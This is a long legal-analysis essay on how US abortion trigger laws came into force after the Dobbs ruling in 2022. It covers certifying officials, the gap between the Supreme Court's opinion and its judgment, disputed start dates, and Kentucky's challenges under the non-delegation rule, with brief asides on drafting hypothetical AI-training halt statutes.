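Of all the certifiers, Fellows had the job best protected from party politics. Under the state's rules, excerpted by the Utah Legislature, a legislative committee employs the general counsel "without regard to political affiliation", with the approval of both chambers, for a six-year term. A little evidence also suggests that his office would give Republican legislators unwelcome advice. In September 2022 Representatives Karianne Lisonbee and Kera Birkeland sent letters about abortion to at least eight recipients, including a doctor and a clinic. When other House members asked the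 legal office about the letters, it questioned their legal footing, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Document state legal officer questioned footing for lawmakers abortion letters*. Lisonbee had been the House sponsor of both laws that Fellows activated in June. But criticising a letter is a much smaller step than keeping a ban dormant, and the general counsel works for the legislature that passed the ban.

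### A fact and a forecast in Mississippi

Mississippi's *Senate Bill 2391* (2007) required the attorney general to make two findings and publish them in the state's administrative bulletin. The ban would begin ten days after publication. The attorney general, Lynn Fitch, certified the findings on Monday 27 June.

Fitch (2022) set out both findings in a short letter to the secretary of state. She determined that the Supreme Court had overruled *Roe* on 24 June, which anybody could check by reading the opinion. She also had to predict that the Court would probably uphold Mississippi's ban. She supported this prediction by quoting the holding in *Dobbs* that "rational-basis review is the appropriate standard" for challenges to state abortion laws. Under that standard, a court upholds a law if the legislature could reasonably have thought the law would serve a legitimate interest. Fitch concluded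 that it was reasonably probable that the ban would meet this standard.

Fitch's letter doesn't explain why the Supreme Court would probably uphold the ban. It names no interest that the ban served and doesn't discuss how narrow the exceptions were. But *Dobbs* supplies a reason, because the Court had accepted there that protecting prenatal life is a legitimate interest and had upheld another Mississippi abortion law on that basis. Her forecast about the Supreme Court was therefore strong. She did not consider the state constitution, which the statute did not require her to do.

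Fitch was certifying that her own side had won. Her office had defended the fifteen-week law in *Dobbs*. It had asked the justices the previous December to end "special rules for abortion cases", as she reminded the public in a statement printed by the Press Register. Nobody had a chance to object before she published the notice. Her letter said that the oral proceedings on the secretary of state's standard form were "not appropriate" for this notice.

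The secretary of state's office published the notice the same day. According to Our Tupelo's *Fitch certifies Mississippi's trigger law banning abortion in nearly all cases*, the state's only abortion clinic, which was also the clinic in *Dobbs*, promised to keep providing abortions as long as the law allowed. The ten days therefore gave the clinic a fixed period to keep seeing patients.

An official who certifies a ruling that the Court never issued can be proved wrong from the public record. A forecast is harder to disprove, because if she predicts that a ban will survive and the Court later strikes it down, she may still have been right that survival was probable. A judge reviewing her forecast could probably check little more than whether she had considered the question and had some basis for her answer.

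An attorney general is also an awkward person to ask, because the same office has to defend the ban in court. If an attorney general announced that the ban would probably fail, its opponents could quote the announcement in their first brief. Even an attorney general with no strong feelings about abortion therefore has a reason to say yes. But one who dislikes the ban can refuse more respectably when asked for a forecast than when asked to confirm a plain fact, because a doubt about the law is enough to justify refusing.

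Only Mississippi and Missouri clearly required an estimate of the odds. According to ASRM's *Arkansas State Summary*, the Arkansas attorney general had only to certify that the Supreme Court had overruled *Roe*'s central holding and so restored the state's authority. In Utah and Wyoming, the certifier also had to compare the ruling with the state's own ban.

### Wyoming's chain of officials

As introduced, the Wyoming Legislature's *Abortion prohibition* (2022) made the attorney general solely responsible for confirming the event. She would review any final Supreme Court decision on abortion, report to a legislative committee within thirty days and, if the decision allowed the ban, certify this to the secretary of state.

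The legislature added the governor to the process before the bill passed. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 57, House of Representatives* (2022), the attorney general reports to the committee and the governor on whether the decision would "fully" authorise enforcement of the ban. The governor then "may, if applicable, certify" the results. The ban begins five days after certification, and the secretary of state must publish the date online.

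Governor Mark Gordon had signed the act in March. On the day of *Dobbs* he called the ruling a decisive win for opponents of abortion but did not guarantee that he would certify (McFarland, 2022, *Supreme Court Ruling Means Abortion In Wyoming Will Be Illegal Shortly*, Cowboy State Daily). The state was still waiting two weeks later, when WyoFile's *Attorneys, physicians scramble to make sense of abortion ban* reported that the attorney general's office had not responded to repeated requests for comment.

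Wyoming's attorney general, Bridget Hill, and Jay Jerde, one of her assistants, delivered their two-page report on 21 July, 27 days after the *Dobbs* ruling. *Report #1465* (Hill and Jerde, 2022) recited the legislature's instructions, quoted two passages in which the Court overruled *Roe* and *Casey* and returned authority over abortion to the people, and concluded that *Dobbs* would fully authorise the ban. They added that "analysis of additional factors" was outside the scope of their review, and that the office stood ready to defend the ban in court. The report could therefore be correct about *Dobbs* without establishing that the ban was lawful in Wyoming. A state judge suspended the ban soon after it took effect on 27 July, partly because she thought constitutional questions needed answers, according to the Associated Press' *Wyoming seeks to expedite case on challenge to abortion ban*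 (2022).

Gordon told McFarland (2022) that he would review the report overnight and consult Hill before going ahead. He certified the next day.

Nothing in the two pages obviously required 27 days. Fellows had reached the same conclusion, from much the same part of the opinion, on the day it came out. Hill may have consulted people or checked points that the two pages don't mention, but it is at least as likely that Hill was working to the thirty-day deadline. The ban's own waiting period after certification was only five days.

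Press accounts also made the governor's part sound more definite than it was. *Abortion Illegal In Wyoming* (McFarland, 2022), a report on the certification, said the governor had up to five days to review the matter, and the ABA Journal wrote that he "must" certify. But the act's only five-day period comes after the certification, and the act says he "may" certify.

### If the official had refused

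If Gordon had read Hill's report and done nothing, supporters of the ban could have asked a court for a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to perform a legal duty. Courts generally will not use it to control a choice that the law leaves to the official, and "may" normally signals a choice. The supporters' best reply would be that "if applicable" removes the choice, because a governor has nothing left to weigh once the attorney general's report is favourable.

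The bill's history counts against them. The original sentence said the attorney general "shall" report and, if applicable, certify. The legislature kept "shall" for the report but wrote "may" for the governor's certification, and a judge would usually assume the difference was deliberate. Before *Dobbs*, Better Wyoming's *Wyoming Legislature passes law to ban abortion*, which opposed the ban, described certification as up to the governor. It suggested that the steps in the procedure might give lawyers or lawmakers a chance to undercut the ban, though it called this a desperate hope.

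Hill had less discretion than Gordon. A court could have ordered her to report by the thirtieth day, but could hardly have told her what to conclude. An unfavourable report would presumably have left the governor with nothing to certify, but it would not have blocked the ban permanently. The act requires a review of "any" final Supreme Court decision on abortion, so the next ruling would have started the process again.

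Mississippi's statute offered less protection against delay. The attorney general "shall publish" her determination, but only "at such time as" she makes it, and the act sets no date for making it. A court could probably have ordered her to publish a determination she had already reached. But she could have studied the question for a year without missing a deadline, and no other official could have acted in her place. The legislators who wrote the clause in 2007 also could not choose who would make the determination. Fitch became attorney general in 2020.

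Missouri's legislature was the only one of the four to provide substitutes. If Schmitt had refused, Parson could have started the ban with a proclamation, and if both had refused, the legislature could have started it by resolution. The ban would have stayed dormant only if all three had declined to act.

Letting any one of several officials certify the event protects well against an unwilling official but makes an overeager one more dangerous, because the ban starts as soon as one of them acts. After a ruling that only partly overruled *Roe*, a cautious governor who thought the condition unmet could not have stopped an attorney general who disagreed. A legislature worried about mistaken certifications would instead require two officials to agree. Wyoming's arrangement comes close to that, and it is also the one that a single reluctant person could most easily have blocked. None of these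 designs guards against both mistakes, so drafters have to decide which they fear more.

The Mississippi, Missouri and Wyoming provisions contain no special procedure for challenging or withdrawing a mistaken certification. Courts can still hear an ordinary lawsuit about it, as the North Dakota ruling shows. But unless a judge acts during a waiting period, the ban binds people while the case goes on, and Missouri and Utah had no waiting period. In Wyoming, the start of the ban also repealed the older law, which prohibited most abortions only after viability. A court that later found the certification invalid would have had to decide whether the older law was still in force.

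The Wyoming House still adopted an amendment in 2023 that relied on certification (Wyoming Legislature, 2023). Under it, a new act would take effect five days after the governor, again on the attorney general's advice, certified that the Wyoming Supreme Court had found the 2022 act unconstitutional.

### Is a certifier worth having?

The best argument for a certifier is that people bound by a new criminal law need to know when it starts. A certification gives them a dated document and a person to hold responsible for it. Doctors in Mississippi could check the administrative bulletin, and those in Wyoming the secretary of state's website. Written reasons also let people check the certifier's reasoning. Anyone who doubted Fellows's conclusion could compare the condition he quoted with the passage from *Dobbs* that he thought satisfied it. Kentucky required no such document before its ban applied.

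Confirmation matters more when the event is hard to see. Anyone could learn on 24 June that the Supreme Court had overruled *Roe*. A dormant AI halt statute might instead depend on a test result inside one company, and somebody would have to establish that result publicly before the law could fairly punish others for continuing to train models.

However, a certifier can hold up a law that the legislature has already passed. A legislature can vote to override a governor's veto of a bill, but Wyoming's act gave legislators no vote if the governor declined to certify. In 2022 they could have responded by passing an ordinary ban with no condition in it, because *Dobbs* left them free to do so. A refusal would therefore have delayed a ban by some months if a majority still supported one, but it could have been permanent if that majority had gone. Whether or not a permanent block would be a good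 outcome, the legislature that wrote the clause presumably did not intend it.

A partisan certifier may also find that the event has happened when it hasn't. Schmitt promised his certification before the Court ruled, and issued it within minutes of the Court releasing more than two hundred pages of opinions. This did no harm, because the overruling was unmistakable and people knew from the leaked draft where to look for it. But if the Court had merely upheld the fifteen-week limit, a Senate candidate who had made the same promise would have had a strong motive to call that an overruling "in part".

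The certifiers of 2022 mostly wanted the bans to start. Leslie Rutledge of Arkansas, who certified within hours, called it her "greatest honor", according to KASU's *Arkansas AG Rutledge certifies trigger law allowing enforcement of abortion ban* (2022). Parson announced that "we have won our fight to protect innocent life". Gordon described himself as a pro-life governor in the statement issued with his certification. Fellows gave no view in his email, but he too had an easy ruling to apply. Hill took the longest, and she finished with three days to spare. Because the officials were willing and the ruling was plain, no court had to decide whether Wyoming's "may" gave the governor a choice, or how long a Mississippi attorney general could have taken to decide.

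## On what date did the bans begin, and could people tell?

Twelve of the thirteen bans took effect, at least on paper, within 62 days of the *Dobbs* ruling. Seven began on 24 June 2022, the day of the ruling, and the other five between 7 July and 25 August. In North Dakota, the thirteenth state, the attorney general announced two start dates, and a judge blocked the ban the day before each one. Some delays were deliberate, because several legislatures had written waiting periods into their laws. But the longest delays came from the difference between the Supreme Court's opinion and its judgment, which hardly anyone outside the courts had needed to tell apart before.

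### An opinion in June and a judgment in July

The opinion is the Court's published decision and reasons. The judgment is the formal order the Court sends to the lower court, which in *Dobbs* was the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court judgment triggers abortion bans in states, legislative action in others*, a law firm's guide from summer 2022, describes the judgment as usually a formality. It lets the appeals court close its file or carry out the justices' instructions. Normally only the parties have reason to notice it, but the *Dobbs* judgment fixed the date on which abortion would become a crime under the trigger laws of Idaho, Tennessee and Texas, none of which was a party to the case.

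The two events are easy to confuse because the Court's docket, the running list of steps in the case, uses the word "judgment" for both. In the copy on SCOTUSblog, a website that follows the Court, the entry for 24 June begins "Judgment REVERSED and case REMANDED", and the entry for 26 July reads "JUDGMENT ISSUED". In June the clerk entered the judgment in the Court's records, and in July the clerk sent a certified copy to the Fifth Circuit. Thirty days from the entry would have ended on 24 July, a month before the bans in those three states began. CBS News' *Four more Republican-led states will ban almost all abortions this week* explained the wait as thirty days from when the justices "formally entered the judgment", several weeks after the ruling. The article had the right end date, but a reader who checked the docket for when the judgment was entered would have found 24 June.

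Under the version of Supreme Court Rule 45 then in force, the judgment went out at least 25 days after the clerk entered it, unless the Court or a justice shortened the time or the parties agreed on an earlier date. The losing side had the same 25 days to ask the justices for a rehearing. Red River Women's Clinic's *Complaint* (2022), filed that July by North Dakota's only abortion clinic, explains the rule. Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 45* gives the period as 32 days because it describes a later version. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2022) for 5 December shows that the 2019 rules stayed in force until the end of that year.

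In practice, the Court was already taking 32 days to issue a judgment after an opinion. It took that long in two cases from early 2022 that the clinic's lawyers cited, *Ramirez v. Collier* and *Hughes v. Northwestern University*, and again in *Dobbs*. A careful reader of the rule in June 2022 would have expected the judgment on 19 July and the three bans on 18 August, but someone going by recent dockets instead would have correctly predicted 26 July and 25 August.

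Rule 45 also gave the parties some control over when the bans began in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas, because legislators there had tied these criminal laws to the Court's judgment. A petition for rehearing delays the judgment until the Court has dealt with it, unless the justices order otherwise. Jackson Women's Health Organization, the Mississippi clinic in the case, could therefore have filed a hopeless petition and probably postponed the bans for as long as the justices took to reject it. The parties could also have made the bans start earlier by agreeing to an earlier judgment. The docket has no entries between 24 June and 26 July, so apparently nobody tried either.

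Other courts relied on *Dobbs* before the judgment issued. Lambert (2023), writing for the Kentucky Supreme Court in *Cameron v. EMW Women's Surgical Center*, recounted that a federal judge lifted an injunction against Kentucky's heartbeat law on 30 June, after the clinic that had won the injunction asked to drop the case because of the ruling. The opinion took effect as precedent at once, so the states that waited for the judgment did not have to. Waiting gave them a final decision, with no rehearing left to ask for, and a month's extra notice, but it made the law less clear to the public, who had seen on the news that *Roe* was overturned and had no reason to expect that a second event mattered.

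### Sixty-two days

The calendar below counts from the day of the ruling. It includes the main court orders, because a ban could take effect under its own terms and a court could block it within days.

| Day | Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 June | The Court releases its opinion. Bans begin in Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota, and, after same-day certifications, in Arkansas, Missouri, Oklahoma and Utah. |
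| 3 | 27 June | Mississippi's attorney general certifies, which starts a ten-day wait. A judge blocks Louisiana's ban. |
| 4 | 28 June | North Dakota's attorney general certifies for the first time. A Texas judge blocks the state's pre-*Roe* ban for some clinics. |
| 6 | 30 June | A judge blocks Kentucky's ban. |
| 7 | 1 July | The Texas Supreme Court overrules the order of 28 June. |
| 13 | 7 July | Mississippi's ban begins. |
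| 25 | 19 July | The time for requesting a rehearing in *Dobbs* runs out. |
| 28 | 22 July | Wyoming's governor certifies, which starts a five-day wait. |
| 32 | 26 July | The Court issues its judgment. The thirty-day waits begin in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas. |
| 33 | 27 July | Wyoming's ban begins, and a judge blocks it the same day. A North Dakota judge finds the June certification premature, and the attorney general certifies again. |
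| 35 | 29 July | A Louisiana appeals court rules that the state can enforce its ban during an appeal. |
| 38 | 1 August | Louisiana's ban is operating again by about this date. |
| 62 | 25 August | Bans begin in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas. A judge blocks North Dakota's ban a day before its new start date. |

The seven bans of day 0 gave nobody time to prepare. The 19th reported that clinic staff had to tell patients already in the waiting room that they could no longer treat them. On 5 July it reported that judges had temporarily blocked three of the seven bans, in Kentucky, Louisiana and Utah. A judge extended Utah's block on 11 July, the day it was due to expire. The 19th also reported that the legal position in some states was changing almost hourly, and it attributed part of the confusion to how little precedent there was for the way such laws take effect.

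In the states with thirty-day waits, it was easier to tell when the bans would begin once the judgment had issued on 26 July. Within days, the attorneys general of Texas and Tennessee had both named 25 August as the start date, according to Reed Smith. Before the judgment, any start date was a forecast. On 5 July, The 19th could report only that the judgment would come no earlier than 20 July.

Idaho had more start dates than the table suggests, because its other abortion laws had their own. On 12 August the Idaho Supreme Court let a law take effect that allowed relatives of an embryo or fetus to sue abortion providers, which CBS News wrote effectively banned most abortions in the state. Idaho also had a heartbeat law that would take effect after a federal appeals court upheld a similar one. The Eleventh Circuit had ruled on Georgia's on 20 July, and Reed Smith warned that, on one interpretation,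 Idaho's penalties could therefore apply from 19 August. The trigger law, a total ban, followed on 25 August. An Idaho doctor might have known the trigger law's exact start date and still not known when performing an abortion would become a crime.

### North Dakota's two start dates

North Dakota was the only state where a court rejected the start date officials had announced because they had counted from the wrong event. According to Reed Smith, the state's 2007 trigger law had focused on the reversal of *Roe* until the legislature changed it in 2019. Under the amended law, the ban would take effect on the thirtieth day after the attorney general certified "the issuance of the judgment" in a decision restoring the states' authority to prohibit abortion "in whole or in part". The certificate had to go to the Legislative Council, whose staff also serve as the legislature's research office.

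On 28 June, four days after the opinion, Attorney General Drew Wrigley wrote to the council's director that the preconditions for enforcing the ban "have been satisfied" and that it would take effect on 28 July, "the thirtieth day after the date of this certification letter". He told a radio programme the same day that this was "crystal clear" to him, as quoted in WDAY Radio's *Wrigley certifies trigger laws making abortions illegal in North Dakota*. The Court had clearly overruled *Roe*, but under the statute he had to certify something else, and the Court would not issue its judgment for another four weeks.

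The North Dakota Legislative Council, which received the letter, accepted it. Its July staff memo, *The Effect of the United States Supreme Court Restoring North Dakota's Authority* (2022), lists 28 July as the start date for both the ban and a separate law against one surgical method of abortion. The memo describes Wrigley as having certified that the Supreme Court "overturned *Roe v. Wade*" and does not mention a judgment. A doctor who distrusted press reports that month and checked with the legislature's own lawyers would therefore have found the wrong date.

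Red River Women's Clinic sued on 6 July. Most of its complaint concerned the state constitution, but it also asked the court to declare that the certification had no legal effect. The clinic argued that the statute allowed the attorney general to certify only the issuance of a judgment, which under the Supreme Court's rules happens weeks after the clerk enters it. It pointed out that the *Dobbs* docket did not yet contain the words "JUDGMENT ISSUED", though the dockets of other cases from the same term did.

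The state's lawyers replied, according to the Associated Press, that Wrigley had met the only condition, which was whether the high court's ruling was clear. That is probably what the legislature cared about, but it is hard to find in the text, which has the word "judgment" and no word like "clear". Wrigley's side had a better argument in the docket entry of 24 June, which recorded a judgment on the same day as the opinion. The Hill's *Judge blocks North Dakota's trigger abortion ban* mentions a filing that attributes a similar view to him, that the opinion and the judgment have the same date. But the statute required the judgment's "issuance", and the Court's records use "issued" only for the later event.

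Burleigh County District Judge Bruce Romanick ruled on 27 July, one day after the judgment issued and one day before the ban was due to start. He found that Wrigley had "prematurely attempted to execute" the trigger (Kolpack, 2022, *Judge puts North Dakota abortion trigger law on hold*, Associated Press). The Hill quoted Romanick as reasoning that the justices could still alter their decision while a rehearing was possible, although he accepted that this was very rare. In *Dobbs* the chance was close to nil, because a rehearing needs a majority and five justices had just joined the opinion. The clinic's argument from the wording is stronger, since it does not depend on how likely the justices were to change their minds. If the legislature had wanted the attorney general to act on the opinion, it could have written "decision" alone.

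Romanick's order was temporary and came from a trial judge, so it is only modest authority for anyone interpreting a similar clause. Shortly after the ruling, without waiting for a higher court to review it, Wrigley told reporters he was taking another certification to the Legislative Council's office. The judgment had issued by then, so this certification was no longer premature.

Sources differ on the new start date for North Dakota's ban. The state's clause counts thirty days from the certification, so counting from 27 July gives Friday 26 August. Wrigley gave that date himself, according to the Washington Examiner, and he had counted the same way in June, from 28 June to 28 July. The Associated Press (2022) also reported on Thursday 25 August that the ban had been set to take effect the next day. Reed Smith groups North Dakota with Idaho, Tennessee and Texas and gives 25 August, which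 would be correct if the thirty days ran from the judgment.

Wrigley's early certification put the ban's start date only one day behind the fastest lawful schedule. If he had waited for the judgment and certified on the day it issued, the ban could have begun on 25 August at the earliest. But the new date was 29 days later than the one he had first announced. Kolpack wrote on 27 July that the order gave the clinic more time to move a few miles to Moorhead, Minnesota, where abortion was legal. The clinic used the extra time and had moved by the time the new date approached.

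The ban did not take effect on that date either. On 25 August, Romanick granted a preliminary injunction while the clinic pursued its claims under the state constitution, which his July order had not addressed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Access Independent Health Services, Inc. v. Wrigley*. If the ban had started on 28 July as announced, he would have had to decide whether to block a law already in force, with the state's only clinic already shut.

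### Louisiana's overlapping bans

Louisiana's automatic ban had no waiting period, but clinics there complained that the state had several bans with different start clauses and that nobody could know which of them applied.

The act that the governor signed a week before *Dobbs* had added to the problem. Its reworded total ban and separate fifteen-week ban would not take effect until 1 August, so a doctor who looked up the law in the last week of June would have found an old ban that had just taken effect and a newer version that nobody could enforce yet.

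The clinics' argument about notice was strongest for the small number of patients with dangerous complications, who most needed a quick answer. Whether a doctor could legally treat them with an abortion depended on the wording of the exceptions, so the doctor had to know which law applied. The argument was weaker for elective abortions. A total ban covers every abortion that a fifteen-week ban covers, so a doctor who wanted to stay out of prison knew to stop elective abortions under either law.

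Louisiana became the first state with a blocked trigger law on 27 June, when a judge stopped its enforcement. Clinics there told The 19th that they had started providing abortions again. According to the Washington Examiner, the ban was blocked, reinstated and blocked again within about a month. On 29 July an appeals court ruled that the state could enforce the ban while it appealed against the block. The Examiner added that it was unclear when a judge would sign the order putting this ruling into effect, so for a few days even people who knew about the ruling could not tell whether the ban was in force.

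The ban was in effect again from about 1 August. In the 38 days since the ruling, it had been on, off, on, off and on again. The June act took effect at about the same time, so the ban that returned was worded differently from the one the judge had blocked in June. The appeals court decided only what should happen during the appeal, not whether the clinics had been right about notice.

### An older ban during the wait in Texas

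The Texas trigger law had the clearest schedule, with a thirty-day wait and no official involved. It should have given clinics and hospitals two months to prepare, but CBS News reported that the state's clinics stopped offering abortions on the day of the ruling.

In Texas, the start date was disputed because of the state's pre-*Roe* ban, the law that the Supreme Court had struck down in *Roe*. Attorney General Ken Paxton argued that with *Roe* gone, prosecutors could enforce that ban immediately, without waiting for the trigger law to take effect. Clinics replied in court that later statutes had repealed it by implication, because legislators had since regulated abortion in ways that made no sense if it was a crime. If the clinics were right, abortion was still legal in Texas until the trigger law took effect, subject to the state's existing ban from about six weeks.

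On 28 June, Judge Christine Weems issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement of the old ban. JURIST's *Texas judge blocks enforcement of state's abortion ban* (2022) reports that she set a further hearing for 12 July. Her order protected only the clinics that had sued, so anyone else still risked prosecution. The Texas Tribune (2022) listed those clinics as the Whole Woman's Health clinics and six others in San Antonio, Austin, Houston and Dallas. The newspaper described the order as a stopgap that could extend access by at most two months, because the trigger law would take effect anyway.

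It lasted three days, until the Texas Supreme Court partly overruled it on 1 July. According to Reed Smith, the justices allowed civil enforcement of the old ban while they considered whether it was still valid, but left criminal prosecution on hold. Yet on 27 July Paxton issued guidance that local prosecutors could already enforce the old ban. The same document correctly gave 25 August as the start of the trigger law, but its claim about the old ban did not match the court's order.

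The problem lay in how two Texas laws overlapped, not in how the state defined its trigger condition. Legislators had written a waiting period into the new ban but not into the old one, which covered much the same conduct. They may have intended this. If they wanted abortion to stop as soon as possible, the old ban was useful to them, and the thirty days may have served only to give prosecutors and state agencies time to prepare for the new penalties. But if the wait was supposed to give doctors fair warning, it failed. The legislature could have prevented this in 2021 with a sentence that repealed the pre-*Roe* ban or suspended it until the new one began.

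### What clinics did in the meantime

A doctor who stops performing abortions a day too late may have committed a felony, which is much worse than losing patients and income by stopping too early. Clinics therefore tended to stop on the earliest date that an official might plausibly defend, so abortion became unavailable in some places before anyone had established that it was illegal.

The best figure for this comes from Kentucky, where a trial judge found that EMW Women's Surgical Center, a clinic in Louisville, turned away almost 200 patients with appointments between the *Dobbs* ruling and the restraining order of 30 June. Justice Lambert repeated the finding in the Kentucky Supreme Court's opinion the following year. The clinic had stopped providing abortions because of the trigger law, under which anyone who performed one faced one to five years in prison. The finding does not show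 how many of the patients came back after 30 June, went to another state or continued their pregnancies. A week's delay would have mattered for some, because EMW provided abortion pills only up to ten weeks of pregnancy.

The ban may not yet have been in force when EMW turned patients away. Kentucky's clause required a "decision" of the US Supreme Court but did not say whether this meant the opinion or the judgment. If it meant the judgment, the clinic could lawfully have seen patients until 26 July. The trial judge thought the start date so unclear that the law was probably unconstitutional for that reason alone. In its account of the background, the Kentucky Supreme Court treated 24 June as the date, which is the more natural reading of a law written to apply "immediately". EMW had no such opinion to rely on in June, and would have been reckless to assume the later date was correct.

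Clinics in West Virginia and Wisconsin, which had no trigger laws, also stopped providing abortions, The 19th reported, because they could not tell whether prosecutors would enforce their states' pre-*Roe* bans. Planned Parenthood of Montana, where abortion remained legal, stopped giving abortion pills to patients from states with bans.

A fixed date made planning easier, but it did not keep most clinics open. In Tennessee, where everyone knew by the end of July that the ban would start on 25 August, only two of the six clinics that had provided abortions were still doing so that month. A heartbeat law already in force had ended most of their work. Patients also had to wait 48 hours between a first visit and an abortion, and the clinic in Memphis told CBS News that it had turned away nearly 100 people at the second appointment because they no longer qualified. Still, unlike EMW's patients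 in the last week of June, the Memphis clinic had notice, so it could choose which patients to fit in before the deadline, expand its midwifery service and prepare a new site in Illinois, three hours' drive to the north.

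## Did the statutes give away the legislature's power?

Opponents of the bans also attacked the trigger mechanism. They argued that if a ban took effect because the US Supreme Court had ruled, or because an attorney general had certified something, then somebody other than the state legislature had decided that it should become law. American constitutions generally forbid that under the non-delegation rule, which bars a legislature from handing its lawmaking power to anyone else. But courts have long allowed contingent legislation, meaning statutes whose operation depends on a later fact or act that the legislature has specified. The abortion trigger laws were probably contingent legislation, but in the Kentucky case that raised the question most directly, only one justice of the state's highest court explained why, and no other justice joined his opinion.

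### Conditions that courts have allowed

The oldest of the leading cases is *The Brig Aurora*. In 1809 Congress banned trade with Britain and France because both were interfering with American shipping, and the ban lapsed in 1810. Congress then passed an act under which, if either country stopped violating American neutral trade and the other did not follow within three months, the restrictions would revive against the other. The president was to proclaim when a country had stopped. In November 1810 James Madison proclaimed that France had revoked its decrees, and officials later seized the *Aurora*'s cargo, which had come from Liverpool. The owner's lawyer argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1813, seeing no reason why Congress could not revive a law conditionally as well as outright.

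The event in that case was a decision by a foreign government, which was free to choose and announced the revocation with the American act in mind. Nobody concluded that Congress had delegated its power to Napoleon. It was also doubtful that the revocation had taken place, because France went on seizing American ships, but Madison's proclamation still revived the restrictions.

*Field v. Clark* (1892) concerned a condition that called for more judgement. A tariff act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods free of duty, but the president had to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American products he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The Court upheld the provision because Congress had fixed the duties that would then apply, and because the president had to act once he reached that conclusion. It called him an agent who was to "ascertain and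 declare the event" on which Congress's will took effect. Two justices thought that deciding what was unreasonable was lawmaking.

Congress went further in 1922, when it let the president set rates himself by raising or lowering a duty by up to half to offset the difference between American and foreign production costs. The Court allowed this in *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. The certifiers of 2022 had little power by comparison. They could decide whether to start a ban that the legislature had already written, but they could not change its terms.

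These cases are about Congress, and state courts apply their own states' constitutions. Sections 27 and 28 of Kentucky's constitution explicitly separate the three branches of government, and Section 29 gives the legislative power to the General Assembly, the state's legislature. Kentucky's courts have held that an act must be "essentially complete on its face", leaving only administrative decisions to others. In *Diemer v. Commonwealth* (1990), they would not let the legislature leave it to others to define a key term in a statute. In *Dawson v. Hamilton* (1958), they struck down an act that adopted federal time standards before a federal agency had set them.

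*Dawson* would matter to anyone drafting a dormant AI halt statute for Kentucky. If the statute halted the training of any model above a danger threshold that an outside institute would publish later, the institute would be writing part of the law. The statute would be much safer from a delegation challenge if the legislature set the threshold itself and the institute only measured whether a model had crossed it.

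### Section 60 and its relatives

Kentucky's constitution also has a narrower rule about how laws start. Under the last sentence of Section 60, the General Assembly may not enact a law "to take effect upon the approval of any other authority than the General Assembly". The sentence exempts laws on the following subjects:

- the sale, loan or gift of liquor;
- bridges, turnpikes and other public roads;
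- public buildings or improvements;
- fencing, and livestock running at large;
- common schools;
- paupers;
- the regulation by counties, cities and towns of their local affairs.

It also allows whatever the constitution expressly provides for elsewhere.

A nineteenth-century legislature might pass a law on one of the exempted subjects and let each county's voters accept or reject it. The framers evidently wrote the sentence to confine that practice to local matters. A Supreme Court decision is very different from a county vote on stray cattle, but the words "any other authority" are broad enough to include a court, and abortion is not among the exemptions.

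An opponent of the trigger ban would have a harder time showing "approval". The Supreme Court did not consider Kentucky's ban in *Dobbs*, let alone approve it. It overruled *Roe*, and Kentucky's legislature had already specified what should follow. To bring the ban under Section 60, a challenger would have to persuade a court that "approval" covers any official act on which a law's start depends.

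Indiana and Oregon have similar clauses with wider wording that does not mention approval. Article 1, Section 25 of Indiana's constitution forbids any law "the taking effect of which shall be made to depend upon any authority", except as the constitution provides. Oregon's framers, who took much of their 1857 constitution from Indiana's, put almost the same words into Article I, Section 21, with an exception for local votes on matters such as the site of a county seat. Read literally, either clause would forbid a ban that took effect when the Supreme Court ruled, because its taking effect would depend on the Court. A judge might resist that reading, since it would also forbid almost any state law that waited for a federal decision. Neither state was among the thirteen, so the abortion bans did not test these clauses. Indiana's legislature passed an ordinary ban in August 2022, after *Dobbs*,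 so it did not need a trigger.

### The complaint in Kentucky

On 27 June 2022, three days after *Dobbs*, EMW Women's Surgical Center, its owner Ernest Marshall and Planned Parenthood sued Kentucky's attorney general, Daniel Cameron, in the trial court in Louisville. Four of their ten counts challenged the way the trigger ban came into force. Another four, two against the ban and two against the state's heartbeat law, claimed violations of their patients' rights to privacy and self-determination. The remaining two only asked for remedies.

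| Claim about the trigger | Sections of the state constitution | Kentucky Supreme Court, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The US Supreme Court, not the legislature, would define what is a crime | 27, 28, 29 | Sent back to the trial court |
| The ban took effect on another authority's approval | 60 | Sent back to the trial court |
| Providers had no fair notice of the start date | 2 | Moot |
| The start date was unintelligible | 27, 28, 29 | Moot |

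According to the Section 60 claim, the ban depended on the approval of both the US Supreme Court and Kentucky's attorney general. But the ban was automatic, and the attorney general had no role in starting it.

After a hearing on 6 July with two witnesses from each side, Judge Mitchell Perry granted a temporary injunction against both laws on 22 July. He relied on *Diemer* and *Dawson* in ruling that the trigger ban unlawfully delegated legislative power. He also ruled that the ban was too vague because its start date was unclear. According to Lambert's summary, the order made no separate finding on Section 60.

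The injunction lasted ten days. On 1 August a single judge of the Court of Appeals lifted it, reasoning that courts must presume a statute valid and that nobody could undo an abortion performed while the case went on. The next day the providers asked the Kentucky Supreme Court to restore the injunction. On 18 August the court declined, but agreed to hear the appeal itself.

*Opening Brief of Attorney General Daniel Cameron* (Kuhn, Nolan and colleagues, 2022) devotes about three of its fifty pages to the delegation and Section 60 claims, and about fourteen to whether the state constitution protected abortion. On delegation, it cites two interstate compacts among other laws, one on pollution of the Ohio River and one on emergency aid, presumably as examples of Kentucky statutes whose operation already depended on what other governments did. This is a good argument, because a reading of Section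 60 strict enough to defeat the trigger ban would also cast doubt on agreements that Kentucky has been party to for decades.

### A ruling that left the question open

The Kentucky Supreme Court's opinion of 16 February 2023 is mostly about who may sue. A plaintiff needs standing, which means a personal injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The trigger ban had forced the providers to turn patients away, which cost them money, and Justice Lambert held that this loss let them challenge it in their own right. Five of the seven justices agreed on that point.

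The providers could not sue on behalf of their patients, however. Kentucky now allows one party to assert another's rights only if a genuine obstacle prevents the other from doing so. The court saw none, because patients could sue under pseudonyms, as the plaintiff in *Roe* had.

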